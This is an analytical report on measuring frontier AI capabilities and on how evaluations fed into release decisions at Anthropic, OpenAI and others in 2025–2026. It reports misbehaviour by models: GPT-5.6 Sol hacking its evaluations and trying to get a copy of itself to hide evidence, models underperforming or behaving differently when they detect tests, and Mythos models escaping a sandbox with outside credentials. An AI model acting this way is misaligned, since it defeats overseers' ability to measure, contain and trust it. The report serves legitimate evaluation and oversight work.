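Companies already keep most of the records needed for the last row. If a company spends more on computing and less on salaries for the same research, it may be replacing people with AI. But capital's share of spending also rises when chips become more expensive, so interpreting it also requires data on the number of researchers and the amount of computing power used. Chan and colleagues likewise recommend combining measures. For example, if a company uses AI for more high-stakes decisions while finding more defects in AI-generated work, that is more worrying than either trend alone.

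They accept that some of this information is too sensitive to publish and suggest that governments collect it confidentially, perhaps releasing only industry-wide totals. Their candidates for this are AI use in high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, how companies divide their computing power, and capital's share of spending. METR's experience supports compulsory reporting, because the check that Anthropic dropped concerned how computing power was divided. Outsiders can estimate that division and the number of researchers from public sources, but less accurately.

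### Use in planning and release decisions

Planners get the longest lead time from the scores of unreleased models and from records of how much research AI does. These come months before public scores, but outsiders get them irregularly and cannot verify most of them. METR's assessment is a good reason to give more weight to a scenario of faster growth and to review plans more often. It is too uncertain, and too specific to one company, to justify doubling the growth rate that planners assume for the field.

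Staff surveys and Anthropic's R&D Automation Index are even weaker evidence. A large rise in either may be worth investigating, but a ministry should not commit a budget because employees feel 12 times as productive or because a model's ratings credited it with a quarter of the research. Real-task success rates would be more useful if companies measured them repeatedly on the same sample of tasks and let an outside group check the results.

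A developer can see the private data but may be tempted to interpret them favourably. It needs the data before it lets its own staff use a new model, because that model can begin helping to build its successor well before any public release. The developer can use the acceleration estimate to help judge how long it has to prepare safeguards for the next model, but not whether a particular model is dangerous. If Anthropic's progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, gains that used to take six months now take a little over three.

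## Tests of a single model before release

To learn whether a particular model is dangerous, the developer has to test that model for specific dangers, because an average across many benchmarks won't reveal them. For example, the developer can test whether someone with modest skills, and the tools and money such a person can get, could use the model to take over a company's network. The developer can also test whether the model, when working alone, stays within the authority its user gave it.

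### Evidence of presence and evidence of absence

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks for practising attacks. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network that an attacker can take over in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

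AISI concluded that Mythos Preview is at least capable of attacking small, weakly defended networks on its own, once someone has given it access. Later failures could not overturn that conclusion unless the test range was faulty. The range has no active defenders and does not penalize the model for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

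Mythos Preview failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which centres on the computers that run industrial equipment. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range. The warning was sensible. By May a newer version of the same model had completed "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

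A success is direct evidence that an ability is present, but a failure has many possible explanations. The tester may have made too few attempts, set too small a budget or supplied poor tools. Even with none of these faults, bad luck can hide a real ability. If a model succeeds with probability p, the chance that it fails n times in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A model that succeeds 10% of the time will fail ten attempts in a row 35% of the time. To be 95% sure of seeing at least one success from a model that succeeds 1% of the time, a tester needs 299 attempts. An attacker who can make ten attempts, each with a 10% chance of success, will probably succeed at least once.

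It is much easier to show that a model can't do a harmful task when it fails at something simpler that the task requires. Two years before the Mythos tests, the best models could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks, so evaluators didn't need hundreds of attempts to conclude that the models could not take over a network. METR (2026) explains that companies could also help rule out biological risks by pointing to benchmarks on which models did worse than experts. Models now beat experts on most of those benchmarks, which removes the easiest argument that they are safe, though it does not prove that they are dangerous.

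### Capability and propensity

AISI had instructed Mythos Preview to attack the network, so its tests measured *capability*, meaning what a model can do when someone is trying to make it succeed. A developer also needs to know the model's *propensities*, meaning what it tends to do without such instructions. One success can establish a capability, but assessing a propensity requires measuring how often the model shows the behavior. That rate is useful only if the test resembles ordinary use.

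In June 2026 METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had run in the same harness. On one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that exposed the tests METR would use to score its work. On another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The tasks did not allow these methods, so the cheating reflects a propensity of the model. METR believes that its harness prompts and the wording of its tasks also influence how often models cheat, so customers could see more or less cheating than the test suggests.

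Some harmful tendencies will be too rare for any affordable test to catch. Suppose a model oversteps its authority once in 10,000 tasks. A test of 1,000 tasks would miss the behaviour about 90% of the time. But if customers gave the model a million tasks a day, it would overstep about 100 times a day.

OpenAI also told METR about incidents from its internal use of GPT-5.6 Sol, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and shared these incidents, because monitoring that catches overt misbehaviour would probably catch worse tendencies too. But METR could become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection rather than to behave well. METR thinks nobody can tell which has happened from an ordinary pre-release test without deep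 access to the company's internal systems.

### Error from few attempts

AISI also reran "The Last Ones" in its May tests. The newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Ten attempts per model are too few to establish a clear lead.

An exact 95% interval for a success rate excludes any rate that would make the observed result too unlikely. For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the upper limit is the rate at which a model would have a 2.5% chance of three or fewer successes, and the lower limit is the rate at which it would have a 2.5% chance of three or more.

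| Completions | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 26% to 88% |

The intervals overlap from 26% to 65%. If the two models were equally good and completed the range nine times between them, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more completions 37% of the time. The results therefore don't show that either model is better. If the models' true completion rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would need about 42 attempts with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That would be expensive, because AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt (a token is a fragment of text, often a short word).

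Two models can differ even when a comparison fails to establish a difference. Epoch AI later concluded that the newer version of Mythos Preview is much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a security flaw. Many early comparisons missed this because they used benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum. Others used the earlier version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5.

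A tester can get more information from each attempt by recording how many steps the model completed. An attempt that stops at step 30 and one that stops at step 3 both count as failures in the completion rate, but the first is a stronger warning that the next version of the model may finish the task. In April, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed an average of 16.

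### Error from scoring

The tester must also decide what counts as a success. When METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol with its usual software tasks, the result depended almost entirely on how METR scored the model's cheating.

| Treatment of attempts with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
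| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, or about 4.6 doublings. At one doubling every four months, the choice of scoring rule would make as much difference as a year and a half of progress.

Each rule has a fault. Counting cheating as failure treats the model as unable to solve the task honestly, when it may have cheated only because that was easier. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

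METR still concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of other leading models. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This was reasonable, but it replaced a failed test of the model with evidence that changes slowly. The trend is a poor substitute when a model departs from it, and release tests exist to catch such models.

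METR could learn more by closing the loopholes or rewording the instructions, and then rerunning the affected tasks. Rerunning them unchanged would not have helped much, since the model could cheat again.

### Error from the harness

The largest measured effect of a harness comes from ARC-AGI-3, a test unrelated to dangerous capabilities. It is a set of simple puzzle games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, gives two best scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%, depending on the harness.

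The lower score comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The higher score comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the record of the game when it gets too long. The higher score also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
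|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The effort setting has a very large effect in the Standard harness but little effect in the Provider Adapter. A tester who tried every effort setting, but only in the Standard harness, would have had good reason to think 62.7% was close to the model's limit.

OpenAI had found the cause with its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

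According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness compares models from different companies under equal conditions, while the Provider Adapter measures what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. A release decision depends on the second measurement. OpenAI uses the same two settings in its own products, so a dangerous ability that appeared only with them switched on would be available to ordinary customers.

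OpenAI had a commercial reason to look for the fault, because a low score on a famous benchmark is embarrassing. Tests for dangerous abilities create the opposite incentive, because a high score can delay a product. Even honest developers may investigate a surprisingly low score less thoroughly when they are relieved to see it.

### Elicitation and models that recognise tests

The harness is one part of elicitation, along with the prompts, the tools, the computing budget and any extra training the tester gives the model. Testers who do too little elicitation will underestimate the model, and they can't tell this from the score. The computing budget alone can determine whether a model solves a task. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task in its main set of cyber tasks. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six tasks that take people more than eight hours on every attempt.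 When AISI removed the limit, GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth on every attempt.

To check whether the token budget is limiting a model's scores, evaluators can raise it until the scores stop rising. Mythos Preview was still improving on "The Last Ones" at 100 million tokens, so AISI's figures are a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve with more tokens.

A model may also recognise that it is in a test and behave differently. Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common, and that in experiments some models have performed worse in evaluations than in other settings. METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment. Neither observation proves that a particular low score is false, but if a model does hold back whenever it detects a test, repeating the test will make the tester more confident in a score that is too low.

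### A slower test closer to the harm

Question-and-answer tests are quick to run because they don't involve a human user. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (May 2026) reports that leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took of the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about fixing problems in laboratory work. Recent models working alone scored 55–61%. Novices who had models to help them scored only 28%, so they missed many questions that the models could answer alone.

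In laboratory work, a person must also turn the model's knowledge into a physical result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of that step. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Participants worked without guidance in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

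Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than 2.5.

The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting it would need more than 600 people, about four times as many as this trial had.

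Other results from the trial suggest that AI helped a little. In the cell culture task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a borderline difference that could be due to chance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. The researchers pooled all the tasks using a statistical model chosen after seeing the data, and estimated the improvement on a typical task at 1.4 times, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence that those models don't have a dramatic effect for novices, but only weak evidence against a moderate effect.

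The result may also understate how much help a more practised user could get from the models. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded a picture for the models to analyse, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. Newer models are better, people are getting used to working with them, and the trial covered novices, not trained biologists.

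The result still surprised most of the specialists. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that 77 forecasters gave median predictions of 12% success without AI and 27% with it. The virologists among them were furthest from the result, at 30% and 40%. After seeing the results, the forecasters who answered a second survey lowered their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. That is a modest change for an eight-week experiment, but probably a larger one than another benchmark score would have produced.

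### The trade between realism and speed

The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. METR notes that four frontier models came out during the trial, and that companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Hong and colleagues gave participants two of the new models as they appeared, GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, so the treatment changed partway through. They published the results in February 2026, six months after the last session.

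No developer could run such a trial for every model. METR proposes running one about every six months and using the results to check the quick benchmarks, which developers would still run on each release. Adding another model to an existing trial is cheap because most of the cost is in setting up the trial and recruiting people.

The proposal depends on two conditions. The first, which METR itself states, is that the developer must be able to tighten a model's safeguards if a later trial reveals a problem. This rules out models with published weights. The second is that the relation between benchmark scores and laboratory results stays roughly constant from one trial to the next. A single trial cannot establish that, and in the first one, high benchmark scores came with little or no practical effect. Learning how high a score has to be before novices start to succeed would take several more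 trials with stronger models.

Cyber ranges are a compromise between the two kinds of test. They require a model to link dozens of steps, as a real attack does, but testers can repeat them without recruiting anyone. They are still less realistic than an attack on a defended network, and AISI plans to add active defenders and monitoring.

### Reducing the error

Testers can reduce some of these errors by repeating the test, but they get more from new tasks than from new attempts at old ones. Suppose a tester draws T tasks at random from those that matter and makes R attempts at each. The variance of the average score is

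B/T + W/(TR)

where B is the variance of the success rate between tasks and W is the average variance of a single attempt at one task. Extra attempts shrink only the second term. Take a model that succeeds 90% of the time on half of the tasks and 10% of the time on the rest, which makes B equal to 0.16 and W equal to 0.09.

| Design | Total attempts | Typical error in the score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tasks, 1 attempt each | 10 | 16 points |
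| 10 tasks, 10 attempts each | 100 | 13 points |
| 40 tasks, 1 attempt each | 40 | 8 points |
| 100 tasks, 1 attempt each | 100 | 5 points |

GPT-5's results on METR's tasks of similar length followed much the same pattern. AISI has only two cyber ranges, so even a thousand attempts at each would leave it uncertain how a model would perform on a third range.

*Held-out tasks* are tasks that testers keep unpublished because a model that saw them in training may recall the answers without having the ability being tested. Even if the tasks are unpublished, a model can find the answers during the test, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it extracted a hidden answer, so testers also have to secure the test environment.

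A fixed budget gives every model the same number of tokens, so a difference between two scores reflects the models more than the testers' choice of budget. But it can also hide an ability that a determined user would bring out by paying for more tokens. AISI openly accepts this drawback and keeps its low limit of 2.5 million tokens because success rates would otherwise be too high to estimate time horizons.

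Independent testers are less likely to make every doubtful choice in the developer's favour, but they still depend on the developer for access. For the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, OpenAI gave METR the final model, a version without the usual guardrails, and the model's unedited reasoning. OpenAI also required its communications and legal staff to approve the report. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on private information. METR asks readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

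An outside tester who uses the same weak harness as the developer will get the same low score. Adding attempts, tasks or testers doesn't correct that error, or the errors caused by a poor scoring rule or a model that performs below its ability in tests. Testers can check for such errors by changing the harness, the budget or the instructions and seeing whether the result changes. If it does, the range of results across reasonable set-ups is a better measure of uncertainty than the interval from any one of them.

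### Why release tests make poor long-run series

Developers cannot replace these tests with a trend line. AISI measured higher cyber scores from a later version of Mythos Preview without any new release, and a forecast based on release dates could not have anticipated that increase. The tests therefore have to use the version the company will deploy.

Release testers should adopt a better harness as soon as one exists, but this makes their scores a bad series for planners, because the score then rises even if the model has not changed. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely repeated comparison between GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%, scored with the Provider Adapter, and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, scored with the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, so about 37 of the 92 points of apparent progress came from the change of harness.

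Release tests also become too easy within a year or two. No model could complete AISI's expert-level hacking challenges before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview solved 73% of them. Testers then have to add harder tasks, which lowers scores even though no model has got worse. AISI's planned ranges with active defenders will probably lower scores in this way.

Keeping the conditions fixed solves only part of the problem. AISI holds its token limit constant so that it can measure a trend, but its estimate of the doubling time for cyber time horizons still fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. Its suite could barely measure the two models because it had only six tasks longer than eight hours and none longer than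 twelve.

Testers can inform both multi-year planning and release decisions by running each model twice, once under fixed conditions and once with the best tools and largest budget available. ARC Prize now does something similar and publishes separately labeled results from its two harnesses.

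## How indicators entered release decisions in 2025 and 2026

A test score affects a release only if the developer has decided how to respond to it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework of rules for responding to test results. The frameworks are based on *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which the developer must add safeguards or stop. They differ in what prompts the developer to check a model and in what counts as reaching a threshold.

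### What triggers an assessment

The early frameworks relied heavily on effective compute. OpenAI's first version, from December 2023, called for new tests at every doubling. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 called for them at every fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's framework of May 2024 at every sixfold increase. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, as in the earlier example, those intervals are about three, six and eight months. But if efficiency alone improves 20-fold a year, the highest estimate, a fourfold increase in effective compute takes under four months instead of six, so a developer could easily be unsure when the next test was due.

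The later versions in the table depend much less on compute.

| Framework | What prompts an assessment | What requires stronger safeguards | Threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 3, February 2026, with later changes) | a risk report every three to six months, and tests before major releases | dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons | a model that could replace the research staff, or a doubled pace of progress |
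| OpenAI (April 2025) | a new frontier model, or an unexpectedly large gain in ability | a "High" or "Critical" level in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or self-improvement | for Critical, a superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | regular early-warning tests | a "critical capability level" in areas such as cyberattacks | AI use that speeds up progress substantially, for example to twice the 2020–2024 pace |

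OpenAI labels the superhuman agent a leading indicator and the faster generation a lagging one. Its pace criterion is much stricter than the others because it requires a fivefold speed-up that lasts several months. OpenAI also has a lower level, High, for a model that is like giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules, so OpenAI's row may soon be out of date.

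### Compute and revenue criteria in law

Lawmakers need criteria that they can apply before anyone has tested a model. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it places additional duties on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar criteria.

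Revenue and training compute are easy criteria to apply because a developer knows both without testing its model. They determine who must assess risks, publish safety plans or report incidents, but they don't measure how dangerous a model is. If training methods keep becoming three times as efficient each year, a developer could match a 10²⁶-operation model three years later with about 4×10²⁴ operations, which is below both the European and the Californian limit. A young company could also have a dangerous model before it has much revenue. European regulators can partly close this gap by designating models below the compute limit as subject to the rules.

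### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is unusual among release rules because one of its two criteria concerns progress across many models, which is normally a planner's question. Zinner and Beacon Bot (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, set out both criteria and quote the company's policy and filings at length. (The article is a newsletter piece, and its second author is a bot.)

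One criterion is a single model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the company's baseline pace of progress, whether measured or expected. AI, rather than extra staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to produce even greater acceleration if it continues.

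Anthropic's October 2024 policy set a similar threshold using effective compute. It would have been met if effective compute grew as much in one year as it would in two years at the 2018–2024 average rate. Anthropic estimated that rate at roughly 35-fold a year, so the threshold was about 35², or over 1,000-fold, in one year. The current version refers to capabilities instead, which avoids the worst uncertainty about algorithmic efficiency but makes the result depend on how the company measures capability and what baseline it chooses.

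Anthropic compares the pace of progress with two demanding baselines: the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest extended progress it has observed without such help. METR's central estimates for October 2026 imply 1.9 times the old pace with AI and about 1.2 times without it. If the pace without AI is the right baseline, progress has sped up by a factor of only 1.6 (1.9/1.2). If AI still accounted for 80% of the increase, as METR estimates, progress would have to reach about 2.7 times the old pace to be double the pace without AI.

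If the baseline is the old trend, however, 1.9 is almost at the threshold. The wording leaves some room for judgement between these readings, so two people could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

### The February risk report

In its first risk report, from February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6 or any weaker Anthropic model would cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate.

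METR criticised Anthropic's staff survey for its small sample and coarse questions, and the company for reporting one missing answer as a negative one. In a small survey, this distorts the results. For example, if nine out of ten people say a model couldn't replace a researcher and the tenth doesn't answer, reporting ten negative answers hides the only person who might have disagreed.

METR's more important objection was to the argument itself, which focused on whether AI could fully automate research and so missed the possibility that AI could speed research up substantially long before that. Such a speedup can bring dangerous abilities much sooner, even while people still make every important decision. The distinction between automating research and speeding it up became central by autumn, when METR found that AI was speeding up Anthropic mainly by assisting its researchers.

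METR agreed with Anthropic's rating because of evidence from after the release of Opus 4.6, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's report. METR recommended larger surveys with finer answer options and asked Anthropic to report evidence that was more of a leading indicator.

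The absence of public reports is a lagging indicator. It was reasonable evidence about a model that many people had already used for months, but a company deciding whether to release a new model would not have this evidence.

### The August risk report

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August 2026, covering the period to 15 July (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). According to ai.rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with noticeably less conviction because its best task-based tests had saturated.

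The company had also changed the thresholds since February. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated definitions for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. The new definitions may well be better, but a planner could not assume that "low" in August meant what it would have meant in February.

In the public version, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. It was fairly confident that causes other than AI had started the speed-up in 2025, though it believed AI had been a key factor in sustaining it. Brinsa reports that Anthropic thought the private version's central estimate, just below 2, was more likely too high than too low.

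METR put one leading indicator at 1.97 and thought the July models might already have crossed the threshold, but it agreed that catastrophic risk from them had been low. According to Zinner and Beacon Bot, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking the threshold had not been crossed by that date.

These positions are compatible, because someone who sees a 35% chance that the company has crossed a line thinks it probably hasn't but finds it plausible that it has. METR complained that the phrase "less than a factor of 2" obscured this. A reader could have taken it to mean 1.2 or 1.5, when a figure of about 2 would have been more informative.

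Anthropic's later disclosures before November gave little sign of an approaching announcement. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, the company judged that the model's contribution to research speed was in line with current trends. The trend was already close to the threshold, so this was not especially reassuring. Three weeks later, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave an estimate of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi.

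### The November filings

The next change appeared in documents for investors. Anthropic filed a prospectus for a planned public share sale, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. It then amended the paragraph on accelerating research twice in just over two weeks.

| Date | Anthropic's disclosure |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred |
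| 2 November | It had failed to identify one in time in the past, and might soon meet its threshold |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold, on the basis of expected future progress |

In the amendment of 2 November, Anthropic stated that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* also reports this. Anthropic removed that statement on 10 November. It based its new determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on observations of current models.

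METR published its assessment on 5 November, between the two amendments. Outsiders can't tell whether it influenced Anthropic's decision. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, wrote that day that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, so the company may already have been coming to the same view.

Anthropic admitted that it noticed a past acceleration only afterwards, even though it has better data than any outsider. This is useful evidence on lead times. The company acknowledged in the filing that much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators.

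A company can be sued for leaving a material risk out of a prospectus, which encourages it to warn early and broadly. It may also have an incentive to predict rapid progress, since that may appeal to investors. These incentives don't make the determination false, but they are reasons to want the forecasts behind it, which Anthropic has not published. METR had access to forecasts of future models' results but couldn't share them because of the redactions. The filing doesn't identify the future models or give the size or timing of the expected acceleration.

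### How a company can meet a threshold when its newest model does not

On 9 November, the day before the second amendment, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic wrote in the system card that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold and that the model did not seem close to replacing the company's research staff.

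The two statements can be far apart and still both be true, because the card assesses one model, while the filing concerns the pace of the whole company, including models it has not finished.

Suppose the baseline pace of progress is 1 unit a year, and the pace rises steadily from 1 to 2 over twelve months and then keeps rising at the same rate. The company makes 1.5 units of progress in those twelve months, so it has not yet observed a year of doubled progress. But it can expect to make 2.5 units in the next year, so it meets the threshold based on expected progress.

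In this example, the forecast reaches 2 after six months and the measurement reaches 2 after eighteen. Both cover the same twelve months of progress, which the company can forecast at the start or measure at the end. Allowing forecasts therefore gives the company an extra year to prepare, but relies on a forecast that the pace will keep rising. If the pace stops rising at 1.6, the forecast will have been a false alarm.

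The two assessments can also differ because of unreleased models, such as the three internal ones in METR's data. A released model's system card may not describe the best model that researchers are using to build the next one.

The two statements are consistent, but that doesn't prove either is right. In the blog post *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) disputes Anthropic's finding that the model had not met the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR, read Anthropic's assessment and the policy and also thought the company had already crossed the threshold. The disagreement comes partly from defining the threshold as a doubling of progress. Stronger models arrive every few months and each contributes to the next, so attributing the acceleration to any single model is somewhat arbitrary.

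### What changed after Anthropic met its threshold

Anthropic has plans for a company in this position. The most distinctive is a system it calls "eyes on everything", which records critical development work and uses AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or other AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research and more systematic tests of whether its models have dangerous goals. It wants its internal testers to become better at finding *jailbreaks* (inputs that get round a model's safeguards) than all the outside testers in its established reward programmes combined.

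None of this requires an automatic halt. The policy contains stronger recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic does not commit to following them on its own. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a list in which the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticises version 3 for abandoning unilateral commitments to slow or stop when the company cannot give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied with examples of costly precautions, including the delay of Mythos.

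By 12 November, Anthropic had not announced that it would change any release because of the threshold. It wrote in the filing that it was still evaluating the implications, and Zinner and Beacon Bot found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page. McCandlish had promised a report within weeks on the company's pace, its position under the policy and new security measures. UA.News reports that Anthropic was also considering changing the policy to preserve human control over the development of frontier models.

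The pace indicator has therefore changed a formal classification and a warning to investors but, as far as the public knows, it has not changed any release. This is understandable because faster progress mainly determines how soon the next safeguards must be ready, and withholding Mythos 5.2 from customers would not necessarily stop Anthropic's own researchers from using it or a better model.

### Capability and behaviour tests at Anthropic

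Tests for particular dangers had a more visible effect. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon (a level it calls CB-1). It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not yet replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one (CB-2). Because of these judgements and the model's cyber ability, the company released it in two forms. Fable has strict safeguards and is available to everyone, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users.

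In version 5.2, as before, an older and weaker Claude model answers when Fable blocks a dangerous request in biology or cybersecurity (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1. Anthropic describes its safeguards as equally robust, so the drop should mean fewer mistaken blocks, but a more permissive filter would also block fewer requests.

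A capability score also doesn't show whether the safeguards required at that score are running. Anthropic introduced blocking filters for biological weapons in May 2025. According to the August report, the filters did not run on chats by Anthropic's contractors until April 2026, which left 133 million chats unprotected. The tests had correctly identified the need for a safeguard, but the failure went unnoticed for eleven months because nobody had an equally good indicator of whether the safeguard was working.

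Anthropic has used evidence about model behaviour to change its risk ratings. In August it raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developers did not intend) from very low to low. Anthropic still released Mythos 5.1, and in the model's card it attributed the increase to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios for Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, an environment meant to isolate a model from other systems. A model could solve most of the tasks only by escaping. The table shows the share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox.

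| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The fall from 39% to 3.1% is far too large to be chance with so many scenarios. But Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 expressed suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, so some of the improvement could come from the models behaving better when they suspect a test. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. It also relied on internal transcripts, outside testers and research into model internals.

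### OpenAI's decisions on Astra

OpenAI treated unresolved tests as a reason for caution with both GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-6 Astra. When it launched GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time, as a precaution. On 7 August, Reuters reported that OpenAI could not rule out that the unreleased Astra had reached the Critical level. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls.

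This reverses the usual burden of proof. An inconclusive test for a dangerous ability leads to an ordinary release if the company must prove the model is dangerous before acting, but to restrictions if it must rule the danger out. For an ability as hard to rule out as hacking, the second rule gives earlier warnings and more false alarms.

On 1 September, OpenAI declared in its post *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model at the Critical cyber level. It began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities. The indicator, a capability test, changed how OpenAI developed Astra and which capabilities different users could access, but did not prevent the release.

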